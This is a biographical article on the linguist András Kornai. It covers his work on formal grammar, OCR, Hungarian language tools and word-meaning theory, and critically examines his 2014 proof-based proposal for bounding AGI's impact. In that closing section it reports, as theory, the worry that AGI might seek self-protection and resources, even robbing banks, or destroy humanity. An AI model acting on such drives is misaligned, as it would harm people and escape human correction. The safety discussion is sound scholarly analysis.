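# András Kornai: mathematical linguist and author of a proof-based approach to AGI safety

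## Education, industrial research and the return to Budapest, 1983 to 2009

András Kornai (born 1957) is a Hungarian mathematical linguist and the son of the economist János Kornai and the sociologist Teréz Laky. He worked in American industrial research for about sixteen years before settling again in Budapest. A 2014 paper brought him into debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial agent at least as capable as humans at all intellectual tasks. In it, he argued that only a mathematical guarantee could keep such an agent from destroying humanity. Because people make mistakes in long proofs, the argument also involves proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a formal proof.

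Most of his earlier work concerned much simpler machines. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols. An automaton with two states can tell whether a string contains an even number of a's. No finite automaton can tell in general whether a run of a's is followed by exactly as many b's, because the count can exceed any fixed number of states. Kornai spent much of his early career studying what a given formal device can and cannot describe.

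### Degrees, and a theory with little in it

Kornai took a degree in mathematics at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest in 1983, with Miklós Ajtai as advisor, and one in linguistics at Stanford in 1991, with Paul Kiparsky. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Andras Kornai*, which lists a dissertation on "X-bar languages", and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. András Kornai* both call the first a Ph.D. *András Kornai's Home Page* calls it only a "mathematics degree", but it describes his Stanford degree just as plainly, and he certainly wrote a doctoral dissertation there, so the wording doesn't show whether the first was a doctorate. Hungarian universities began to award the PhD only after a law of 1993. Before that, the main research degree was the candidacy, which the Academy of Sciences awarded, and Kornai (1994), in *On Hungarian Morphology*, dates the formal defence of his candidate's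 thesis to September 1989. So the 1983 degree was probably a diploma or an old-style university doctorate, and "PhD" a loose translation of it.

The Budapest thesis grew into a joint paper with Geoffrey Pullum, a linguist then at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The paper was about X-bar theory, the standard account at the time of how words combine into phrases. In this theory, every phrase is built around a head word of the same kind. In "a student of linguistics", the head is the noun "student" (N), "student of linguistics" is a larger nominal unit (N′), and the whole is a complete noun phrase (N″). The primes, or bars, count levels above the head. Linguists hoped such a scheme would narrow the possible analyses of a sentence, perhaps to one.

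Kornai and Pullum's *The X-bar Theory of Phrase Structure* (1990) turned the informal literature into six exact conditions on context-free grammars. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each rewrite one symbol as a string of symbols, such as S → NP VP for "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". Every phrase category must derive from a word category (Lexicality). Each phrase must contain a unit of its own kind, called its head, exactly one level down (Succession). All categories must have the same highest level (Uniformity). Everything except the head must be a complete phrase (Maximality) that can be left out (Optionality). The symbol for a whole sentence must be a top-level phrase (Centrality).

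The central theorem is that the first five conditions exclude nothing once a grammar may contain silent words, which the leading syntactic theories of the day allowed freely: for any context-free grammar, there is an X-bar grammar that generates the same sentences. The proof shows how to construct it. The rule S → NP VP, for example, has no head. The proof makes S a new word category whose only member is silent, and replaces the rule with S′ → S NP′ VP′. The phrase S′ now has a head one level down, as the theory requires, and the head adds nothing to the sentence. Every other rule is converted in the same way, and each real word category forms a one-word phrase of its own.

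Optionality does exclude some languages, because a grammar that lets speakers drop any non-head cannot guarantee that a run of a's comes with an equal number of b's. In practice, though, linguists ignored this condition more than any other, with good reason, because English speakers can't shorten "Lee doesn't have a car" to "Lee doesn't have".

Kornai and Pullum argue that a linguist who accepts the conditions of X-bar theory has still committed to nothing about which languages can be described. This holds, they say, even if nobody would propose the ugly grammars that the recipe produces. That seems right for strings of words, but syntacticians care at least as much about the trees that a grammar assigns to those strings, and on trees the paper ends with a call for more research. The paper does keep one part of the theory, a single function that maps each phrase label to the label of its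 head. It holds that this function contains all the theory's real content and that the bars are unnecessary.

If silent words are banned, a change as small as allowing a second kind of top-level symbol considerably enlarges the class of X-bar languages. Kornai and Pullum thought theories in which small changes have such large and unpredictable effects were not worth pursuing, and they advised linguists to work out what a condition does before adopting it.

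### *Formal Phonology*

The Stanford dissertation applies the same treatment to sound. *Formal Phonology* (Kornai 1995) starts from a split between phonologists and speech engineers. Phonologists described speech with abstract features, such as voicing or high tone, but had almost no algorithms, while the engineers had good statistical algorithms but used almost no features. Kornai thought the engineers had reached a local optimum and that phonology was the best place to look for the next idea.

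Kornai formalized autosegmental phonology, which places features on parallel tiers, with lines connecting them. For example, a vowel with a falling tone is one unit on the vowel tier with lines to two units on the tone tier, first High and then Low. The lines may not cross. Phonologists drew these diagrams by intuition, and Kornai defined exactly which ones are well formed. He also showed how to encode them as strings in a near-optimal way, showed that no optimal encoding exists, and proved that finite automata can carry out the theory's rules. This extended a 1970 result about the older phonology, which treats speech as a single sequence of sounds.

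For speech recognition, Kornai proposed "structured Markov models", in which each feature has its own small statistical model, so that features can change at different times, as they do in real speech. He expected these models to be very successful but acknowledged that they were "unproven in practice". The breakthrough in speech recognition came some fifteen years later from deep neural networks, and phonological features played little part in it.

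### Reading text with the tools of speech recognition

Kornai was on the research staff of IBM from 1993 to 1997 and a senior scientist at BBN, a research contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1997 and 1998, according to Academia Europaea's *András Kornai*. The bookseller Akademibokhandeln also lists Xerox and the start-ups Calera, MAD and MindSpeak, without dates. His work at Xerox seems to date from the late 1980s, because his computer model of Hungarian word forms was running at the company's Palo Alto laboratory when he defended his candidate's thesis.

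At IBM and BBN he worked on optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images of text into text. OCR systems of the time usually cut the image into characters, classified each one, and then consulted a dictionary. In *An HMM-Based Legal Amount Field OCR System for Checks*, Kornai, Mohiuddin and Connell (1995) identified the first step as the problem. The system had to cut the image before recognizing any characters, and if it treated a joined "cl" as a single letter, even a perfect classifier would fail. Passing every possible way of cutting the image to the later steps didn't help, because the number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text.

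Speech engineers had already met this problem, since spoken sounds have no gaps between them either, and had addressed it with the hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM is in effect a finite automaton that moves from state to state with certain probabilities, and each state produces an output, also with a certain probability. The observer sees only the outputs and has to infer the states.

The BBN system is the clearest example of how the method carries over to print. Lu, Bazzi and colleagues, in *A Robust, Language-Independent OCR System* (1999, with Kornai among the co-authors), took BBN's existing speech recogniser and changed only the front end. It works like this:

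1. The program straightens the page, finds the lines of text, and slides a narrow window along each line. A window is about a fifteenth of the line's height in width and overlaps the next by two thirds. Position along the line now plays the part that time plays in speech.
2. It divides each window into 20 cells and measures simple things such as the share of black pixels and how that share changes from cell to cell. That gives 80 numbers, which a statistical procedure compresses to 15.
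3. Each character has a model with 14 states in a row. A state may repeat or be skipped, so the same model fits a wide "a" and a narrow one. A word is just its characters' models joined end to end.
4. For training, the program needs images of lines and their transcriptions, but nobody has to mark where one character stops and the next begins. The training algorithm adjusts the probabilities until the models make the observed images as likely as possible.
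5. To read a new line, the program searches for the text W that maximises P(W) × P(O | W), where O is the sequence of windows. P(W) is the probability of the text in the language, which can be estimated from any large body of writing. P(O | W) is the probability that the character models would produce those windows.

The last step finds the best reading, which also determines where each letter begins and ends. The procedure does not depend on the script, and Lu and colleagues tested this on three very different ones. With a 30,000-word lexicon, the character error rate was 1.1% for English and 3.3% for Arabic, whose letters join even in print. On a Chinese newspaper it was 1.5%, and 7% for characters the system had seen only in computer-generated samples.

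Handwriting was harder, and the results were more mixed than the theory would suggest. On isolated handwritten letters, a neural network got 93.8% right, while the best HMM that Kornai and colleagues trained on the same kind of features got 91.9%. The case for HMMs therefore depended on joined-up writing, such as the amounts written in words on checks. Kornai's *HMM Recognition of Personal Checks* describes two years of work on a system to read these amounts.

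Kornai then worked on addresses on US mail, where the advantage reversed. *An Experimental HMM-Based Postal OCR System* (1997) compared two versions of the same HMM system, one that used sliding windows and one that first cut the writing into pieces. The version that cut first did better by about 10% on average. Kornai's explanation was that writing on envelopes, unlike writing on checks, is mostly unconnected, so a system that ignores the gaps loses information. He also acknowledged that the test collection contained little cursive writing and too little data to train a sophisticated HMM. Neither version was ready for postal use. The better one chose the correct state 84.5% of the time from a list of about three candidates, and the correct city 18.6% of the time from a list of about 410.

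A later Academia Europaea biography calls Kornai a pioneer in extending HMMs to character recognition. It would be more exact to call him one of several, since Lu and colleagues cite other groups that extracted features from thin slices of text in much the same way.

After BBN, he moved from work on reading documents to work on searching them. He was principal scientist at Belmont Research in 1999 and 2000, then chief scientist at the search company Northern Light until 2002 and at MetaCarta until 2009. MetaCarta worked on geographic search software, which picks out the place names in a document, works out which places they refer to (Paris in France or Paris in Texas), and lets the user search by map.

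### Tools for Hungarian

While at MetaCarta, Kornai was also an honorary professor at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, and he and colleagues in Budapest developed a family of free programs for Hungarian. A Hungarian word can take so many endings that its forms run into the thousands, so a spelling checker can't simply store a list of correct words. Kornai had addressed this problem in his 1980s thesis, for which he wrote rules for inflection and tested them on over twenty thousand stems. His database later became one of three main sources for morphdb.hu, a shared lexical resource for the language.

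Hunspell, which László Németh built under Kornai's direction, is a spelling checker that stores stems with rules for their endings. It accepts a word if it can split it into a stem and endings that the rules allow, a method that suits many languages besides Hungarian. According to Academia Europaea's biography of Kornai, Hunspell had over 100 million downloads as of 2019 and comes as standard with Firefox, Thunderbird, OpenOffice and LibreOffice. The biography gives no source for the download figure, and the list of programs is better evidence of Hunspell's reach because most people who use it don't know its name.

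The other two tools serve researchers, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for them. HunPos, by Péter Halácsy, Kornai and Csaba Oravecz (2007), labels each word in a text as a noun, verb or other part of speech. It is also a hidden Markov model, with parts of speech as the hidden states and words as the visible outputs. HunAlign, mainly the work of Dániel Varga, matches a text with its translation sentence by sentence, which produces the raw material for dictionaries and machine translation.

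### Back in Budapest

In 2009, two years after publishing the textbook *Mathematical Linguistics*, Kornai left MetaCarta and returned to SZTAKI, the computer science research institute of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, as senior scientific advisor. He had been on its staff in the 1980s. He also kept affiliations in Massachusetts, at Harvard in 2009–10 and at Boston University until 2017, first in the computer science department and then at its Hariri Institute for computing. The Budapest University of Technology and Economics made him a full professor in 2014.

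Kornai received the Hungarian Academy's doctorate in 2001 and the Association for Computing Machinery's Distinguished Scientist award in 2009. He was president of the computational linguists' special interest group on the mathematics of language in 2013 and was elected to Academia Europaea in 2019. SZTAKI's undated staff page, *András Kornai*, lists him as a research advisor and includes publications up to 2023. The BME Human Language Technology group's page, *András Kornai*, lists him as a professor in the university's Department of Algebra and includes publications from 2024. There is no sign that either post had changed by late 2026, but there is also no dated confirmation that he still held them.

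## From Mathematical Linguistics to a theory of word meaning, 2007 to 2024

*Mathematical Linguistics* covers most of what Kornai had worked on by then, from phonology to handwriting recognition. The book came out at the end of November 2007, when Brett (2007) announced it for the publisher, Springer, on a mailing list for linguists. Some catalogues date it 2007 and others 2008, which is probably the date on the title page.

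Kornai wrote *Mathematical Linguistics* for mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, and assumed a good deal of mathematics but no linguistics. Most books with similar titles teach some mathematics to linguists. After an introduction and a chapter on ways of generating sets of strings, the book has a chapter each on phonology, morphology (the structure of words), syntax and semantics. It then covers complexity, spends two chapters on pattern recognition, and concludes with Kornai's own views.

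Kornai starts from axioms and asks what a formal device can describe, and how compactly, whereas computational linguistics textbooks mainly teach students to build working systems. One theorem counts the tier diagrams of autosegmental phonology. The number of ways to connect two tiers of n units each without crossing lines grows roughly as (6 + 4√2)ⁿ, or about 11.7ⁿ. Any encoding of these diagrams as strings, such as the one in *Formal Phonology*, therefore needs about 3.5 bits per position along the tiers.

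A simpler example from the book, balanced brackets, shows the difference between generating a language and testing for membership in it. A grammar can generate all the balanced strings with three rules: S → (S), S → SS, and S → nothing. To test a string, a program can keep a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The string is balanced if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. For (()()) the total runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string passes. For )( the total falls to −1 at the first bracket, so the program can stop there and reject the string. No finite automaton can perform this test, just as none can check that a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's, but the test takes only one pass through the string.

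Kornai says in his conclusion that the search for fast algorithms holds the field together. Bach and Bach (2013), a linguist and a computer scientist who reviewed the book for *Language*, weren't convinced and thought he had actually organized it by the architecture of formal systems.

Reviewers admired the book and worried about who could read it. Rodríguez (2008), in the journal *Machine Translation*, called it "fascinating". Sproat and Gîrju (2008), in *Computational Linguistics*, thought Kornai was probably the only person who could have written it. But they found the mathematics too hard for most linguists, and said the book didn't explain terms such as "heavy NP shift" for mathematicians. They also listed factual errors, for example about Latin cases and Korean letters. Kornai put an annotated copy of the review online in 2009, defending most of these points and conceding a few.

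Bach and Bach found more slips. The most instructive is in the logical translation of "a woman", where Kornai wrote "there is an x such that *if* x is a woman, then P(x)" instead of "x is a woman *and* P(x)". The faulty version is true whenever something exists that is not a woman. They still recommended the book warmly, though as a long expository article rather than a textbook.

That formula comes from the chapter on semantics, which presents the theory of the logician Richard Montague, who translated sentences into logic and worked out the conditions under which they are true. Kornai stressed the limits of theories that do this only for small artificial fragments of a language. Such theories also explain little about the meaning of individual words, which became his main subject.

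### Unreadable vectors and circular dictionaries

Computational linguists usually represent the meaning of a word as a vector, a list of typically 300 numbers. A program learns these vectors from billions of words of text, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Adding and subtracting vectors can give sensible results. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". But a person can't tell from the 300 numbers for "king" that a king is a man or that he rules a country.

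Kornai's 2010 paper *The Algebra of Lexical Semantics* starts from the observation that dictionaries are circular. The first English dictionary, from 1604, defines "heathen" as "gentile" and "gentile" as "heathen". The usual remedy is to leave a small set of words undefined and define all others through them. The Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a theory by the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, has 63 such words. The definitions in the *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English* use a vocabulary of about 2,200.

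Kornai and his students began with a list of about 3,500 words, including Longman's, and wrote a program that removes any word the remaining ones can define. The result is 4lang, a dictionary of concepts named after the four languages of its original labels (English, Hungarian, Latin and Polish). The version in Kornai's textbook *Semantics* (2019) had about 1,200 words. The version in his *Vector Semantics* (2023), which is free to read online, has 739 words in 776 senses. He expects the core to shrink eventually to fewer than 200 senses.

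Kornai doesn't expect to eliminate circular definitions, though. Longman leaves all seven days of the week undefined. Leaving one undefined would be enough, because the others can be defined from it, but the choice of day would be arbitrary. Kornai prefers to define each day through the others and to treat every definition as an equation. Neither x + y = 5 nor x − y = 1 gives the value of x by itself, but together they give x = 3 and y = 2. Similarly, a single circular definition doesn't determine a word's meaning, but all the definitions in the lexicon together might constrain the meanings of all its words.

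*Semantics* implemented the definitions as a kind of automaton. It is a textbook for students of linguistics, computer science, cognitive science and philosophy, and includes a passage on AGI and slavery. Kornai later admitted that using automata had only postponed the question of how anyone could learn the definitions, since automata are hard to learn from data. *Vector Semantics* uses geometry instead, so the definitions can be connected with word vectors.

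### The notation of 4lang

A 4lang definition is a short list of clauses that stands for a graph. The concepts are the nodes, and only three kinds of link connect them:

- **0** means "is" or "is a". It covers both "John is brave" and "a dog is an animal".
- **1** connects a predicate to its subject.
- **2** connects a predicate to its object.

Predicates such as "in", "has" and "cause" are nodes, so they don't need their own link types. The definition of "blood" is `liquid, in body, red`. Links of type 0 connect "blood" to "liquid" and "red". The clause `in body` lacks a subject, and by convention the defined word fills the gap, so blood is in the body. The definition of "mud" includes `water in`, which lacks an object, so the water is in the mud.

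Kornai's system has no link for an indirect object, so he breaks verbs with three participants into smaller relations. For example, selling something means causing the buyer to have it, while the buyer causes the seller to have money. Each relation has only a subject and an object, and the object can be a whole clause, such as "the buyer has the goods".

The entry for "pain", without its catalogue number and part of speech, is `bad, sensation, injury cause_`. It works like this:

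1. The words `bad` and `sensation` stand alone, so pain has a 0 link to each. Pain is bad, and it is a sensation.
2. The clause `injury cause_` has a subject but no object. Pain fills the gap, so a 1 link runs from `cause_` to "injury" and a 2 link from `cause_` to "pain". With the order reversed, `cause_ injury` would mean that pain causes injury. The underscore marks "cause" as a technical term of the system.
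3. A reader can replace any word with its own definition. "Injury" is `damage, body has`, which makes pain a bad sensation caused by damage that a body has.

"Joy" is simply `sensation, good`, so the two entries differ in one evaluative word, in the cause, and in the order of their clauses. The first clause counts as the head and carries the most weight, so pain is primarily something bad and joy is primarily a sensation. It isn't clear that Kornai intended this.

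The clause about injury is a bigger difficulty. 4lang puts angle brackets around anything that holds only by default, and `injury` has none, so an ordinary headache doesn't strictly qualify as pain. Kornai could reply that 4lang describes a naive view of the world, which may be false. For example, he keeps the heart as the seat of love.

He also leaves most factual knowledge to encyclopedias. He defines both "greyhound" and "rottweiler" simply as `dog`. If these definitions were ordinary equations, the two words would have the same meaning. Kornai says that a definition may be an inequality, and in practice most definitions seem to state that one meaning lies within another.

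### Regions instead of points

Kornai represents the meanings of most words as regions, partly because a point can't lie within another point. The regions are polytopes, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons, with flat faces. Each face comes from a yes-or-no test for a feature. A feature consists of a vector f and a threshold b, and a point v has the feature if the scalar product v · f is greater than b, so the points that pass the test are all those on one side of a flat boundary. An adjective typically corresponds to one such test and a noun to several together, while a proper name is a single point. Kornai wants to describe each noun with fewer than ten features from a shared stock of perhaps 500 to 1,200, which would make the regions far easier to interpret than 300 unlabelled numbers.

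The definitions now describe how regions of space relate to each other. "Water" is defined as `liquid, lack colour, lack taste, lack smell, life need`. Its region lies inside the region for liquid and outside the regions for colour, taste and smell. The region for life lies inside the region of things that need water. The region for "pain" lies inside the region for "sensation" and on the bad side of a boundary. A relation such as `cause_` is a matrix. Here it maps the region for injury to the region of its effects, which must also contain the region for pain.

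Regions also help with ambiguity. An ordinary word vector for "bark" is a weighted sum of the vectors for the sound and the covering of a tree, and nothing in it shows that it combines two meanings. With polytopes, "bark" has two separate regions and "boat" has one. In *Poliszémia politópokkal* ("Polysemy via polytopes"), Kornai claims that polytopes solve the old problem of telling unrelated meanings of a word from related ones. They do give a way to state the difference, but somebody still has to decide how many regions a word gets, and in 4lang the people who write the entries make that decision.

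People can also understand each other without having identical concepts. Two speakers may draw the boundary of "fork" a little differently, but nearly everything either would call a fork falls inside both regions. "Pink elephant" refers to the region where "pink" and "elephant" overlap, even though no real animal falls inside it.

The full system has 760 unknown vectors and 16 unknown matrices, with one equation for each definition. Kornai's simplest way to solve it is substitution, as in school algebra. "Atmosphere" is defined as `air, Earth has`, so it can be eliminated by defining rain as coming from the air that the Earth has. Each substitution leaves fewer unknowns but longer definitions. A few basic terms are defined only by themselves, so their equations don't help. In 2023, translating the definitions into equations automatically was still a goal, so it was an open question whether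 the system determines meanings as precisely as Kornai hopes, since statements of containment constrain them only loosely.

### Tests, and the challenge from language models

Tests so far have covered the graphs more than the geometry. In 2013, Kornai and colleagues built a program that acted as a railway ticket clerk in Budapest. One customer had said, roughly, "To Felsőgöd please one such pensioner". The program took the destination from the case ending on the town's name and assumed that the journey started at the station. It found the right discount by following definitions from "pensioner" to "pension" to "old age". They later moved the system to air travel without rebuilding it. This is good evidence that definitions can fill in what people leave unsaid, but Kornai reports no success rate.

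Lexical entailment is a more standard test, in which a program has to decide whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Chains of 0 links provide this information. The task was the subject of an international competition in 2020. According to Kornai, Ádám Kovács and colleagues showed in 2022 that 4lang graphs can improve the results of neural systems. He gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how much the definitions add. Other colleagues used the graphs to measure how similar two words are and to extract obligations from Vienna's building regulations.

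Large language models pass such tests, and much harder ones, without any dictionary of this kind. Kornai had seen the beginning of this when he wrote *Vector Semantics*. He regarded the learning of syntax as largely solved, and thought that the fluent text of models like GPT-3 refuted every theory of an inborn "language organ". He defends 4lang by saying it has other aims. Models train on billions of words, while a child hears a few million at most, and linguists want a theory that explains how the child learns from so few. He also held that neural systems alone cannot, even in principle, acquire structured representations of meaning. That now looks too strong, at least as a claim about what they can produce, since a current model can write a structured definition on request. This doesn't show whether the model relies on anything similar internally.

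Kornai's better argument is that a person can check an explanation built from a chain of definitions. Decades ago, he writes, neural networks could already judge credit applications better than loan officers, but banks avoided using them because they couldn't have justified a refusal in court. He later proposed using 4lang to make an AI's internal signals readable. One weakness is that his colleagues' program for turning dictionary text into 4lang graphs first runs a neural parser, whose mistakes are as hard to explain as any other network's.

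The project has also been slow to reduce its defining set to a small core. In an April 2024 lecture series, also called *Vector Semantics*, Kornai (2024) put the set at 770 entries, almost the same as in the book, and acknowledged that 4lang does not suit technical vocabulary. A Hungarian translation of the book, *Vektorszemantika*, appeared in 2024.

### Digital language death

Systems that learn from billions of words are of little use for languages with hardly any text online, and in *Digital Language Death*, Kornai (2013) tried to count those languages. He collected data on 8,426 languages, including the number of speakers, the size and quality of the Wikipedia edition, and whether a free spelling checker exists. He then chose clear examples of four classes: thriving, vital, heritage (online only as an object of study, like Sanskrit) and still (no detectable use online). He trained statistical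 classifiers on these examples and used them to sort the rest. The combined vote of the ten best classifiers rated about 170 languages (2%) as established online or on the way there, another 140 (1.7%) as borderline, and over 96% as digitally dead. The classifiers separated living from dead languages with 95 to 100% accuracy, but only on the clear examples Kornai had picked. The main result depends more on the raw data than on the classifiers, because 6,541 of the languages had no trace of online use in any of his main sources. His conclusion that the digitally dead languages can never recover is less certain, since the data cover only June 2012 to March 2013.

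## The argument for bounding AGI by proof, 2012 to 2014

In December 2012, a conference at the University of Oxford on the impacts and risks of AGI included a paper by Kornai. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, organised the event alongside the annual meeting of AGI researchers. According to the conference volume's editorial, Müller's *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), the organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions.

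Kornai seems not to have explained why he took up the subject, but he had been interested in it for at least four years. In *On the proper definition of information* (2008), written for a computer ethics conference, he suggested that programs might come to copy themselves and control part of their environment, as genes do. He wanted to give them obligations "from the get-go". He also sketched a simulated world whose inhabitants can damage each other's memories, and wondered whether a moral code might emerge there. His example was the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle of generic consistency (PGC), which requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own.

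*Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the final version of the Oxford paper, also centres on the PGC. In it, Kornai thanks Michael Bukatin, Abram Demski, William Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser for "cogent criticism", but doesn't say what they criticised. Muehlhauser worked at the Singularity Institute, where in 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky had sought mathematical guarantees that AGI would be friendly to humans. Kornai thought this idea had met resistance partly because it was unclear what kind of mathematics would provide the guarantees, and he set out to identify one.

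### A crude limit that is certain

Kornai's "method of bounds" settles a hard question with a crude but certain limit. Suppose somebody with 1,000 books wants to keep the best possible 500, and has a computer that can rate a billion selections per second. The exact number of selections is tedious to work out, but a lower limit is easy:

1. Each book is either in or out, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ selections of all sizes, or about 10³⁰¹.
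2. A selection can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 books, which makes 1,001 possible sizes.
3. No size allows more selections than 500 does. That size therefore accounts for at least 1/1,001 of the total, or about 10²⁹⁸ selections.

The computer would need 10²⁸⁹ seconds, far longer than the universe will last. A faster computer wouldn't help, because by one physicist's estimate the whole universe can perform only about 10¹²⁰ operations. The true number of selections is about 25 times the limit, but this doesn't change the answer.

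Kornai wanted a limit of this kind on AGI. He asked only for a guarantee that it would not destroy humanity, whatever its utility function (the numerical score that many theories assume an agent tries to maximise). He gave up on predicting what an AGI would do in each situation, and on making it share human values or work for human benefit.

### One error in 10⁶⁴ operations

To decide how strong the guarantee must be, Kornai borrowed a rule from the design of radioactive equipment, which should emit far less radiation than people receive from nature. For the natural background, he used the rate of great mass extinctions, five in the past half billion years, or one every 10⁸ years. He defined the threat from AGI as a machine "pushing the wrong button", and assumed that its processor could perform at most one operation per Planck time, a tiny unit that he treated as a physical limit on speed.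 He put this at 10⁵⁶ operations a year, or 10⁶⁴ over 10⁸ years. The machine could therefore fail at most once in 10⁶⁴ operations, and less often with a safety margin.

The yearly figure is too high. A Planck time is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds and a year is about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives roughly 6 × 10⁵⁰ operations a year and a target of one error in about 10⁵⁹. The slip doesn't affect Kornai's conclusion, since he only needs the target to be far beyond physical measurement.

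A more serious problem is that he treats every operation as a separate chance of disaster. Most operations in a computer can't trigger one, and the failures that people fear from AGI are not independent. A machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous throughout its operation, always for the same reason. Without the assumption of separate chances, the enormous exponent disappears and the target is less than one disaster in 10⁸ years, which would still be very hard to demonstrate for a machine nobody has built.

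Readers noticed this early. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Bounding the impact of AGI*, presented excerpts from the conference version, and one commenter compared the target to the reliability of computer chips. Rare accidents, such as a tree falling on a house and crushing a laptop, destroy all of a chip's transistors at once, and making each transistor more reliable cannot prevent them. Another commenter objected to Kornai's description of the natural background as about 10 deaths a year (a billion deaths every 10⁸ years), because extinction would also prevent all future generations. This objection is fair, but the calculation of 10⁶⁴ does not use the number of deaths.

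### Why only a short proof would do

Physicists know the electron's g-factor to about 12 digits and the gravitational constant to only 4. Kornai estimates that each further digit of precision takes at least two decades. He concludes that no physical safeguard can close a gap of over 50 orders of magnitude (about 47 with the corrected sum), leaving mathematics as the only option.

This compares the number of digits in a measurement with a failure rate, which is a different thing. Engineers build very reliable digital machines from imprecise parts by correcting errors. A machine guided by a proof would also still be physical, and Kornai himself mentions that a large enough burst of gamma rays can always reset part of a computer's memory. So a proof could rule out certain mistakes in reasoning, but it couldn't bring the failure rate of the whole machine down to one in 10⁶⁴.

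The case for short proofs is stronger. Mathematicians make mistakes too, and a false proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, stood from 1879 to 1890. Proof checkers can find such errors, but at the time they needed a lot of human help. Fifteen people, many of them working part-time, took six years to check one 255-page proof about groups. The classification of finite simple groups fills some 20,000 pages, and only a couple of hundred people can judge it. Kornai imagines a superior intelligence that offers these experts a bet in which they get $100 if the proof is correct and die if it is not. He doubts many would accept.

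Kornai thinks nearly everyone who knows the proof of the first Sylow theorem would take the same bet on it. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements, subject to a few rules. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. Sylow's theorem says that if a power of a prime number divides the size of a finite group, the group contains a group of that size. Since 4 is a power of 2 and divides 12, the clock must contain a group of four hours, which are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Two people took two weeks to check the proof by computer, in 350 lines.

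No AGI, however intelligent, will ever build a finite group that violates this theorem. Kornai says that he has already bound all future AGIs in a small way, and that the remaining task is to bind them to ethical principles "the same way".

### From purposes to rights

The ethical argument comes from Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth was an ethical rationalist, meaning that he thought a supreme moral principle follows from reason alone, so that anyone who denies it contradicts himself. His argument addresses a prospective purposive agent (PPA), any being that can act for a purpose and reason about its actions. Kornai takes it that every AGI will be a PPA by definition. He sets out the main steps from the agent's point of view, and leaves gaps in the numbering because he keeps that of a longer summary:

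- (1) "I do X voluntarily for some purpose E."
- (2) "E is good." The agent means only that E is worth pursuing by its own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* points out that a burglar can say this about a burglary.
- (3) "My freedom and well-being are necessary conditions of my agency." Freedom is control over one's own behaviour. Well-being covers life, health and whatever else successful action generally requires.
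- (4) "My freedom and well-being are necessary goods." The agent needs them whatever its purposes are.
- (5) "I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being." In other words, others ought not to take them away.
- (9) "Other PPAs have a claim right to theirs." The agent's only ground for claiming the right was that it is an agent, and so are they.
- (13) "Every PPA has a claim right to its freedom and well-being."

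Few AI researchers would object to the first four steps. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom had already argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and Kornai sees freedom and well-being as a subset of the things such an AI would seek. Omohundro, though, considers these drives dangerous because they could lead even a chess program to rob banks. The argument therefore depends on whether the later steps can show that an agent that needs something must respect the needs of others.

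Gewirth gets from (4) to (5) by considering an agent that denies having the right. It would have to accept that others may take away what it needs for everything it does, and he says no agent can accept this. Beyleveld writes in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that the philosopher Kai Nielsen was among the critics who thought Gewirth had confused two senses of "must". A burglar must have a ladder to reach a high window, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to let him have one.

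Beyleveld, who wrote the book-length defence that Kornai relies on, rejects this criticism. He says an agent that doesn't accept the "ought" has misunderstood what it is to be an agent. But he also says this "ought" isn't purely logical, which is awkward for Kornai, who hoped to derive the PGC from logic without further axioms.

A different objection to the move from (5) to (9) is that every agent might have to claim rights for itself without any agent having to honour the claims of others. Two chess players, for example, must each hold "I should win" for the same reason, but neither has to conclude that the other should win. Beyleveld lists, as a separate condition of the argument, that each agent must treat other agents' necessary commitments as binding on itself.

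Kornai answers two general criticisms but doesn't examine these two steps in detail. E. J. Bond had complained that Gewirth reduces moral evil to "logical error". Kornai accepts the description and says this is the point of the whole enterprise, because if wickedness is a kind of incompetence, more competent AGIs will restrain less competent ones. He acknowledges that this process has often failed among humans, citing the Third Reich and Cambodia.

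Nielsen had written that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong". His essay appeared in Regis's *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism* (1984), a collection of critics' papers with Gewirth's replies. Kornai answers that looking for holes in the argument is as useful as repairing them, and that a formal proof should replace the debate. That is reasonable, but a formal proof can show only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and a critic who rejects the step from needing something to having a right to it can reject any premise that justifies that step.

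Gewirth's argument is also long, and Kornai prefers short proofs. The full version runs to 380 pages and Beyleveld's skeleton version to 60. As a warm-up, Kornai formalises a remark of Thomas Aquinas that even God can't create a mountain without creating a valley. He defines a mountain as land higher than the land around it, so anyone who makes a mountain also makes the lower land, or valley, that the definition requires. Gewirth's argument would need a logic that also handles intentions over time, rights, and agents that reason about each other's reasoning. Kornai judged formalising it hard but feasible, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) later encoded the argument for a computer in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*.

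Even a perfect proof of the PGC would not bind AGIs the way Sylow's theorem binds anyone constructing a group. Sylow's theorem limits which groups can exist, so no one can construct one that violates it, whether or not they believe it. The PGC concerns what an agent ought to accept, and an agent can understand it perfectly and still violate it, as people do every day. The laws of arithmetic are a closer comparison, since an accountant can still write 13 as the sum of 7 and 5.

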